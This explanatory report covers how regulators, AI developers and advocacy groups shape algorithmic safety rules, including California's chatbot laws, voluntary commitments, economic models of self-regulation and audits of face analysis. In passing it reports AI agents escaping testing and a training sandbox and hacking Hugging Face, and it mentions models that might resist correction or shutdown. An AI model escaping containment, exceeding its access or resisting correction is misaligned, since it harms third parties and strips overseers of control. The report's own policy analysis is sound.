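# How regulators, leading developers and civil society shape the safety oversight of algorithmic systems

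## The three parties and what each needs from the others

Safety oversight of algorithmic systems means setting and enforcing limits on software that scores, ranks, recognises, recommends or generates, from face recognition used by police to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of this oversight comes from three kinds of party, and rules seldom come from one of them alone. Regulators are the public bodies that make or enforce the rules, such as legislatures, governors, agencies, attorneys general and the European Commission. Leading developers are the large companies that build the most widely used or most capable systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Civil society means the organisations outside government and industry that try to influence the rules, such as advocacy groups, watchdogs, unions and academic researchers.

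California's law on chatbots and children, for instance, developed over eleven months as the parties responded to one another. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have made companies meet safety requirements before offering minors a companion chatbot, one that maintains a personal relationship with its user. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had sponsored the bill. OpenAI and other technology companies had lobbied against it, KQED reported in *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom signed a less strict chatbot law, SB 243, that month.

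Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure, which would let voters enact the rules directly. In December OpenAI filed a rival measure that largely repeated SB 243. Under both texts, the measure with more votes would prevail, according to CalMatters (2026). On January 9, 2026 the two sides merged their measures, and Common Sense gave up, among other things, its proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. Other advocates attacked the merger, and in March a coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. Late in the summer the legislature passed its own bill, Adam's Law, 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. The bill is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. OpenAI negotiated over the text and then supported the bill, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026.

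### The main terms

An algorithmic system is software that turns data into a score, a ranking, a decision or new content, with consequences for people. Safety is harder to define because the parties use the word for different things. Groups that campaign on children, consumers or civil rights mostly mean preventing harm to identifiable people, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm or a scoring tool treating one race worse than another. Groups concerned with catastrophic risk mean preventing rare events with many victims, such as a biological attack that a model made possible. Bill drafters define catastrophe with numerical thresholds. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 sets them at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured.

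A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Statutes set the threshold by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model, and often by the developer's revenue as well. Developers of these models publish safety frameworks, which state the severe risks they test for and what they will do at given levels of risk. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a company or system meets a stated standard. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law.

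Adjustment is a change in one party's conduct caused by another party's move, or by the expectation of one. OpenAI's ballot measure looks like a clear case. It came soon after Common Sense's measure on the same subject and included a clause that mattered only if a competing measure also reached the ballot. The company's later support for a state law is harder to interpret. Families were suing it over teenagers' suicides in the same months, and it might have supported the law for that reason even if no advocacy group had been involved.

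### Regulators

Regulators can use the law to forbid a product, impose liability, demand documents and withhold permission. They want to protect residents, but they also answer to voters and like to keep a large industry at home. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, showed all of this when OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to restructure. His office investigated for a year and a half. His statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), described "extensive negotiations" and listed the concessions: charitable assets would serve their intended purpose, the company would prioritise safety, and OpenAI would stay in California.

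Regulators lack inside knowledge. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that frontier research sits in private firms and moves faster than the policy cycle. Legislators therefore learn about the systems partly from the companies they mean to regulate. OpenAI described its role in the talks on Adam's Law as educating policymakers about how the latest models work (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). It argued that chatbots differ from social media because they have no endless scroll, and it cited its own data to show that most teenagers use them for specific projects. The argument may well be right, but a legislator who wants to check it needs usage records that OpenAI holds. Such dependence is one route to regulatory capture, in which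 a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

Regulators also disagree among themselves. Governor Newsom defied a White House push to leave the technology alone when he signed California's chatbot safety law, SB 243, in 2025, as CTV News reported in *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures*. State senator Steve Padilla, who co-authored Adam's Law, accused Washington of "catering to their tech oligarchs" in the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, found that comprehensive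 federal measures against catastrophic risk seemed unlikely within five to ten years.

### Leading developers

The companies own the systems, know the most about them and decide when to release them. They also have money to spend on politics. They need legal certainty, which they cannot create themselves, and public trust, which they can create only in part.

On certainty, OpenAI argued in 2025 that state-by-state rules would cause confusion and cost too much to comply with, and it favoured efforts in Congress and the White House to impose a moratorium on them. A year later it was helping to shape such rules. Forlini calls this a 180-degree change, though it may be less than that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has personally given tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that may spend without limit on elections) that opposes state AI laws. In September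 2026 the fund was still paying to have them preempted, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. Although the money is Brockman's and not the company's, the two efforts fit together well enough. OpenAI helps shape the state laws that are going to pass anyway, while the super PAC works for a federal law that would displace them.

Trust can be lost quickly. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. But in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law, after its own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

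Developers disagree over particular bills. Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI fought it. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, the two disagreed again in August 2026, with Google on OpenAI's side, over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Some of these differences follow from what a company sells. Anthropic does not allow users under 18, and in the talks on Adam's Law it negotiated its way out of complying at all.

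### Civil society

Advocacy groups can publicise harms, test products, bring or support lawsuits, mobilise voters and write bills for legislators to introduce, but they cannot order anyone to act. Common Sense did several of these things within a year. EPIC, a privacy group that joined the coalition against the merged ballot measure, publishes a model chatbot bill that any legislator may introduce.

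Civil society groups' weakness is their limited access to developers' data and systems. The coalition's letter to OpenAI, summarised by EPIC (2026), rested on two figures. The first, that at least seven families had sued over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, was public. The second, that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, was available only because OpenAI had disclosed it. As a partial remedy, Romanosky and colleagues recommend disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours that protect researchers who probe these systems from legal action. A more ambitious idea is tripartism, which gives public interest groups a formal place in regulation alongside the regulator and the firm.

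Like the other two parties, civil society is divided. John Bennett, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, was first alarmed that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without the child and consumer advocates who had been lobbying alongside it, as LAist reported in *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. His group also objected that the ballot measure defined protection around "severe harms", which the group believed left out emotional distress.

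Groups concerned with catastrophic risk want different things, and their sharpest quarrel of 2026 was with Anthropic, the developer closest to them. On October 16 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would let the government block a model only when the risk was foreseeable, imminent and above the damage thresholds already mentioned, and only after the Commerce Department had persuaded a federal court. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, it would preempt state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. The laws it would preempt were largely the ones that catastrophic-risk groups care about. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026),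 in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Yet in June a safety group had complained that the same two members' draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By October 20 Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the preemption wording, which it called "not precise enough". Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, explained that congressional offices had asked to see its policy ideas in bill form and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a circulated bill is inherently a request, so an opening offer this low was itself bad news. The critics, who had no power beyond publicity, had won a concession on one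 part of the text within four days.

Private parties can also affect safety in ways other than campaigning. Cibralic and colleagues drew on a literature review, interviews with practitioners and five tabletop exercises to sort what business and civil society can do into three roles. Developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI can manage technical risks, for instance by making an executive responsible for them. Large purchasers, investors and insurers can make safety a condition of doing business. Employers, unions, charities and professional bodies can help people through job losses and other shocks. The researchers judged these actions feasible under present law, but that doesn't show how many firms or unions take them. An insurer's refusal to cover a product may well get a developer to act faster than a letter from a coalition would.

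### What firms, unions and NGOs told the European Commission

The European Commission's consultation of February to June 2020 offers a broader sample of positions than public quarrels, which show the loudest ones. It was held a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and drew 1,216 contributions. Political scientists who studied them excluded 460 from respondents they could not identify, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. About 40 percent of the remaining 505 came from companies and business associations.

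The researchers asked six questions about concerns such as safety risks, breaches of fundamental rights and discrimination, and six about possible legal requirements such as human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability. Respondents answered each on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged each set of answers into a score and estimated the typical score for each type of respondent.

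| Respondent | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs, including consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Unions, public authorities and others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business was less worried and wanted lighter rules, but it still rated mandatory requirements above 4 out of 5. Technology firms scored 4.06 on requirements and other businesses 4.22, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Country mattered more than whether a business was a technology firm. Predicted business support fell from about 4.4 in countries with the weakest commercial AI sectors to about 4.1 in those with the strongest, and the gap between business and everyone else grew.

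These scores may be misleading because respondents chose to take part, the study pooled unions with public authorities, and the answers predate ChatGPT by more than two years. A company also risks little by calling human oversight important in a questionnaire. When the European Parliament adopted a specific text in June 2023, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for laxer regulation. So the finding that nearly everyone favours rules is probably true but not very informative, because the disagreements are about the rules' wording, their thresholds and who enforces them.

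### Why the parties fight and bargain at once

Each party can harm the others' interests, and none can get everything it wants alone. The California ballot fight shows how this can lead to a deal. Without one, OpenAI would have had to campaign against a child-safety measure and might have ended up with new bans on its product. Such campaigns can be expensive. In 2020, DoorDash, Uber and other gig-work companies spent $200 million to win a single California vote. Common Sense faced a well-funded opponent and a rival measure that, with more votes, would have left state law roughly unchanged. Merging the measures let both sides avoid these risks. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense, presented the approach as strategy and said he would use any political tool available to get most of what he wanted.

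A bargain between two parties can leave a third worse off. Bennett objected that once voters approve a measure, the legislature needs a two-thirds vote to change it, so a weak compromise would be hard to repair as the technology changed. That same rigidity is useful to a company seeking legal certainty.

The groups outside the deal could still turn to the legislature. Adam's Law gives families a right to sue over several kinds of violation, a right EPIC had accused the ballot measure of limiting. The law also requires independent audits, with the findings going to the attorney general. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, another of its authors, said they had negotiated for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards". OpenAI supported the result anyway. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, expected the law to "set the standard for AI youth safety", and one standard that other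 states copy is easier for the company to follow than the many different ones it had complained of a year earlier. The bill's authors gained OpenAI's endorsement when they sent it to Governor Newsom, who had vetoed AB 1064, a bill OpenAI opposed.

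## How the threat of law produces voluntary safety measures

OpenAI filed its California ballot measure after Common Sense had proposed a stricter one. A company can also restrain itself before anyone has drafted a law, in the hope that fewer people will then want one. It usually does so through a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires. Leading developers have made such promises to the White House, at an international summit and in their own safety frameworks. Economists who studied polluting industries have a theory of why firms do this, which implies that the promises should weaken when the threat of legislation passes.

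### Restraint as a way to keep a law away

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled voluntary restraint as a three-stage game. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut, which may be none. The model treats this choice as binding, as when a firm builds cleaner technology into its plant. Consumers, who buy the product but dislike the pollution, then see what the firms have done and decide whether to fight for a law. Fighting is expensive because consumers have to learn about the problem, find one another, agree on a strategy and lobby against firms that are lobbying too. The spending on each side determines how much the law adds to the voluntary cut. In the last stage, the firms make and sell their goods, at a cost that rises with the total cut.

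Each side looks ahead, so the economists solved the game backwards. A voluntary cut leaves consumers with less to gain from a fight. It also makes firms resist harder, because each further cut costs them more than the last. Let z be the voluntary cut, f the fixed cost of organising, S(z) consumers' welfare if they stay out, and F(z) their welfare if they fight, after lobbying expenses but before f. The smallest cut that keeps consumers out solves S(z) = F(z) − f. Firms make that cut if it is at least as profitable as cutting nothing and fighting.

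How much firms offer in voluntary safety measures therefore depends on how hard it is to organise against them. If organising is so hard that nobody would try, firms offer nothing. As it gets easier, they have to offer more to prevent a law. Once organising is easy enough, the necessary offer may cost firms more than fighting the law, in which case they again offer nothing. Firms that can coordinate can prevent a law in more cases than firms acting separately, which would each like the others to bear the expense.

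This simplified example is not in the 2000 article. Suppose a law would set a safety level L. A campaign for it costs advocates c and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the company's voluntary level v stays in place, so the campaign's expected gain is p(L − v). Advocates do not campaign if that gain is no more than c, so the smallest promise that deters them is v = L − c/p. With L = 10 and c = 4, the company has to promise 5 when the chance of a law is 0.8, but only 2 when it is 0.5. At 0.4 it does not have to promise anything, because the campaign's expected gain no longer exceeds its cost. Between the first two cases, p falls by three-eighths and v by three-fifths, so the promise shrinks proportionally faster than the threat.

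A very cheap campaign can discourage the company from making a voluntary promise, contrary to what the organisers would expect. If c were 1 and p were 0.8, the company would have to promise 8.75, but if it promised nothing and fought, it would face an expected level of only 8. A company that cared only about the expected level would therefore fight.

The example also depends on the promise lasting. If a company can withdraw it once advocates stop campaigning, the advocates should give it less weight or campaign anyway. Withdrawing a promise is easier for a developer, which can rewrite a policy document in an afternoon, than for a factory that would have to remove its filters.

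### Who gains from a law that never comes

Maxwell and colleagues found that when firms forestall a law by making a voluntary cut, both they and consumers end up better off than if firms had done nothing and the two sides had fought over the law. Firms must gain, since otherwise they would not have made the cut. Consumers would gain even if they still fought, because the total cut would be larger and they would spend less on lobbying. If they choose not to fight, staying out must be at least as good for them as fighting. The proof requires that neither side's lobbying has much effect on how effective the other side's lobbying is.

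The simplified example has the same property. With p at 0.8 and no promise, a campaign is worth 8 − 4 = 4 to advocates, while the promise gives them 5 without a campaign. But the safety level is then 5 instead of an expected 8. In the pollution model, the people who save the cost of a campaign also breathe the air, whereas with AI they are mostly not the people affected by the lower safety level. Encode or Common Sense might reasonably decide that a campaign is not worth the money, and everyone else would live with the result. The welfare result is therefore a weak argument for relying on developers' promises. It is limited even for pollution, since the economists also showed that lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and that voluntary cuts can be even further from the best level.

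The public is worse off if the regulator can negotiate. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator that can reach an agreement with a firm or, failing that, seek a law that passes with probability p. The regulator can raise p by gathering evidence and making the case to legislators, but each increase takes more effort than the last. It raises p until the added effort per unit of probability equals the benefit of the law, U(q\*) − U(r), where U is social welfare, q\* the ideal level and r what the firm already does on its own. If the firm raises r, the law becomes less valuable, so the regulator puts in less effort and p falls. The firm then negotiates under a weaker threat and gets an easier agreement.

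In this model, self-regulation lowers welfare when an agreement with the regulator follows and raises it when the regulator can only legislate. Without earlier self-regulation, an agreement is better than going straight to legislation. Since governments can't forbid firms to behave well, Fleckinger and Glachant asked whether governments should give up agreements instead. They found that the answer depends on who has more bargaining power. Self-regulation does no harm if the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not whether it passes.

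Egorov and Harstad (2017) concluded that firms restrain themselves to forestall regulation when a regulator is active, and that activists lose in this case. Activists gain when there is no active regulator and firms restrain themselves to avert or end boycotts.

### Evidence from factories and from opinion experiments

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on 17 toxic chemicals whose release was then unregulated. American factories released 40 percent less of them in 1992 than in 1987. The economists measured the threat of law in each state by the share of residents who belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two environmental groups, reasoning that where many environmentalists are already organised, they can mount a campaign at lower cost. Because pollution might affect membership, they used the membership predicted from each state's education, voting and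 other traits. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of output and made larger cuts over the period.

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve their releases of 17 chemicals by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Releases fell 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22 percent for the other chemicals whose releases companies had to report.

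Both findings fit the theory, but neither isolates the effect of the threat of law. States with educated, Democratic-leaning populations may have had different factories or more demanding customers. The agency may have picked chemicals whose releases were easy to cut. Companies had also been publishing their chemical releases since 1989, and those whose share prices fell most on the first disclosure later cut more than their peers. Pressure from investors would explain those cuts just as well.

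Experiments can examine the mechanism more directly. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) studied voters, environmental activists and government officials, the three groups whose demands would produce a law. They asked participants how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary effort by industry and asked again. The effort was either deep (containers with 70 percent recycled content) or shallow (30 percent), and either all companies or only half had joined.

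Modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, most strongly when the whole industry took part. Malhotra (2019) described simulations based on the results, in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases when industry did nothing, 16 percent when every company made a shallow effort, and 4 percent when every company made a deep one. Most of the political benefit therefore came from getting every company to join, and more than doubling the recycled content added fairly little. However, these figures come from stated opinions about packaging, and in a real campaign critics would point out that 30 percent recycled content is not very much.

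Two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that announced changes in company practice can also increase public support for a law requiring them, though the effect varied with people's politics. An announcement may persuade some people that a problem is real, or that solving it is affordable.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

The first large set of AI promises to a government came in July 2023, when the Biden White House announced commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more joined in September and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of dangers, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their systems can and can't do. They intended to follow the commitments until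 regulations on the same issues came into force. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then released.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the team then settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, and Apple scored lowest at 13.

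| Indicator | Companies that satisfied it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its systems can do | 16 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Supports efforts to help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described its products' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. Companies scored an average of 17 percent for protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. Some of those zeros mean little, because a company that guards its weights without saying how scores the same as one that leaves them exposed, and several signatories hardly develop models. The commitments created no body to check compliance, so outsiders had to rely on what companies chose to publish.

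The scores don't show whether the promises changed anything. Companies in the first round averaged 69 percent and those in the second about 45 percent, although both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices matched the text better. If that is right, the White House mostly got companies to write down what they were already doing. In the terms of Malhotra's experiments, it was close to a broad, shallow effort.

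The researchers also stopped scoring too early to test what happens when the threat of law weakens. Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed some mandatory duties on developers. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, three weeks after the scoring ended, though the voluntary commitments formally remained in place.

Sixteen companies made more specific promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 and define the point at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that point, it would not develop or deploy the model. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. It is easier to check whether a company published a framework on time than whether it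 kept a promise to empower its safety teams. But the companies chose their own thresholds and could change them later.

### What developers added to their frameworks and what they took out

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It removed persuasion from the list of severe risks it tracks and said it would handle persuasion through product rules, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. It also added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

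Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September, meaning the misuse of models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour. It also extended its coverage of models that might interfere with attempts to correct them or shut them down. It presented both changes as the result of research into those risks. The two companies faced much the same legislators in 2025, so a general fall in the threat of law can't explain why one dropped persuasion while the other added a very similar risk.

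The most important commitment to be dropped was Anthropic's promise, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 the company stopped promising to do this regardless of what its rivals did, and added published safety goals and regular risk reports. It explained that pausing alone would do little good while others continued, that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear than it had hoped, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

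The last reason fits the theory's prediction that promises weaken as the threat of law recedes, but Anthropic was describing a different problem. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, a firm restrains itself to avoid a law. Anthropic's complaint was that no law had come to bind its competitors, which left it bearing a burden they could avoid. Both accounts predict weaker promises when legislation looks less likely, so the timing can't show which is right. A company's lobbying is better evidence, since a company that wants to avoid a law should oppose it and one that wants its rivals bound should support it. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which favours its own account. Its draft federal bill of October 2026, which set a high bar for blocking a model, fits that account less well.

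The threat of federal law receded in this period while California passed SB 53, which has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. These developers can therefore no longer drop their frameworks altogether, but they can still weaken the commitments in them.

### The capability limits proposed in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 some developers were asking for restraint that would bind all of them. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called building smarter AI imperative and presented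 the limits as compatible with it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the statement did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They chose perplexity as their yardstick, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a week or so earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and improving to one in eight lowers it to 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the figures would give competitors a clearer view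 of where OpenAI stood.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he released Anthropic's loss curve and said he was "responding in kind". He agreed that companies need shared measures but saw three problems with a limit based on loss. First, developers measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so the figure misses what the model gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Second, companies could easily manipulate the figure. Third, a cap on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the cap does not apply.

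Kaplan's disclosure is an unusually clear case of adjustment because he named the move he was responding to. But this was one developer adjusting to another, with no regulator involved. Critics may also have influenced the disclosure. When OpenAI released its figures, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company and said it had shared more than Anthropic.

The proposal itself is harder to explain, though the theory of forestalled laws has some support. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, and an agreement that covers every leading company but sets no level of effort resembles the broad, shallow effort that did so well in the packaging experiments. OpenAI's leaders had also been working against regulation by other means. When the company published an earlier set of policy ideas in April, Nathan Calvin of Encode told Fortune (2026) that they were a real improvement on previous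 ones, but he pointed to donations from OpenAI's executives to the super PAC Leading the Future. Brockman, one of the super PAC's largest donors, signed the November statement.

On the other hand, a company trying to avoid a law would not normally ask for one. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki, in a September essay, wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Earlier that year, he and Altman had called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

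Competition explains more of this. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A company that has paused gains from any rule, voluntary or not, that makes its rivals pause too. Anthropic has been open about the same incentive. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic said it would expect these figures to change if developers coordinated on pace. It also planned to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's.

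New technical knowledge probably mattered too, and it best explains the timing. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in August. In a September essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki warned that developers could not yet align or monitor their models reliably enough to keep scaling at full speed for long. The September pause came after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. These events would have alarmed OpenAI's researchers even if no legislature had been considering a bill. They also made a bill more likely, so they could have led to the proposal either by alarming researchers or by increasing the threat of law.

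Fear of accidents and the wish to bind competitors seem to explain most of what OpenAI's and Anthropic's scientists proposed, and the threat of law seems to explain rather less. That judgement could be wrong, because OpenAI has not yet set the first limit. Until it names a number, the proposal requires nothing of it beyond the loss figures it has already published. In the simplified example, a company that doesn't expect a strict law makes a similarly undemanding promise.

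## How tests by outsiders change what companies build

Outsiders such as researchers or journalists can also put pressure on a company by testing its product and publishing results that name the company. Customers, campaigners or regulators react, and the company changes the product. The outsiders then repeat the test, because the company's announcement of a fix doesn't prove that the fault is gone. Any of these steps can fail. For instance, the company may dispute the method or repair only what the outsiders measured.

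Face analysis software and Facebook housing advertisements are two cases in which outsiders reached the stage of repeating the test. Most of the figures below describe systems from 2016 to 2024 and do not show how well current products work.

### Naming the companies whose face analysis failed

Some commercial software guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found a reason developers might not have noticed that it worked badly for some people. People with lighter skin made up 79.6 percent of one standard photo collection for testing such software and 86.2 percent of another. If a program were wrong about 1 percent of lighter faces and 20 percent of darker ones, its overall error on the second collection would be under 4 percent, which looks acceptable.

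The researchers collected a more balanced set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each face by sex and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology, and ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three products got the sex wrong for fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was between 20.8 and 34.7 percent. Random guessing would be wrong about 50 percent of the time.

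For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three products again in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the 2018 study had not covered.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first test | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
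| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months, and their overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, had overall errors of 8.66 and 6.60 percent. Their results for darker-skinned women were similar to those of the named companies before the audit came out. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace regardless of the audit, Amazon and Kairos should have done better.

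This is good evidence that naming the companies had an effect, but it isn't conclusive. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in the first round, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. A difference-in-differences comparison would need measurements of both groups before and after the naming. The first study also didn't choose companies at random, and Microsoft and IBM may already have been developing better models. Finally, the second test used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have tuned its software to posed portraits of politicians without improving it as much on other pictures.

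Amazon disputed the result, arguing that the researchers had used an outdated version of its product, Rekognition, and that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face against a police database. The second point is correct, so an error rate for one task doesn't necessarily apply to the other. Still, a company that had overlooked darker-skinned women in one product might well have overlooked them in another.

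Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering software that infers gender, age or emotion from faces, so outsiders have no current version to test.

### The police moratoria of 2020

Companies made their largest concession on face recognition two years after *Gender Shades*, and a test was not the immediate cause. In May 2020 a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. On June 8 IBM said it would no longer sell general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year on June 10. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until there was a national law on it.

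Three competitors acted within four days, so they must have been responding to the protests and to one another. Amazon had rejected the audit's findings the year before. The audits probably still mattered, because they gave campaigners a specific, well-known reason to object to the technology, but they had not been enough to make Amazon stop selling it.

Amazon said it hoped its one-year moratorium would give Congress time to write suitable rules. Congress passed no such law, and in 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely. In 2023 IBM took on a contract for a British Home Office biometrics platform that was to include face matching. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 position. Meanwhile, police forces could buy from companies that had made no such promise, such as Clearview AI. Such a moratorium stops some customers from getting a product but doesn't fix the product,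 and the company decides what the moratorium covers.

### Facebook's housing advertisements, from the advertiser's choices to the algorithm's

The dispute over housing advertisements lasted much longer and involved the law from the start, because the US Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in advertising homes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that people advertising homes on Facebook could hide their ads from African Americans and other groups. Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, promised to prevent this. When ProPublica tried again later, it was able to buy discriminatory housing ads that passed the review meant to block them (Insurance Journal, 2019).

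Anyone with a credit card could have repeated this test, and Facebook could hardly dispute the result. Publicity did not solve the problem, but the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Communications Workers of America and others kept up legal pressure, and Facebook settled with them in March 2019. It agreed to remove targeting options that described or related to groups protected by the Act. According to Fortune (2019), housing, employment and credit advertisers would have to certify that they complied with anti-discrimination law, and users would be able to look up housing ads aimed at people anywhere in the country.

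Facebook also changed its Lookalike Audience tool, which found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. The new version, Special Ad Audience, was not supposed to consider the protected categories.

The settlement dealt mainly with how advertisers choose an audience, but Facebook's own software decides which people in that audience actually see the ad. Whenever a user is about to see an ad, the company holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

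Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose an ad has a bid of 100 and a quality score of 1, and the software predicts that 3 percent of men and 2 percent of women will click. The ad's total value is 4 for men and 3 for women. It would beat a rival ad worth 3.5 in every auction for a man and lose to it in every auction for a woman, even though the advertiser asked to reach both equally.

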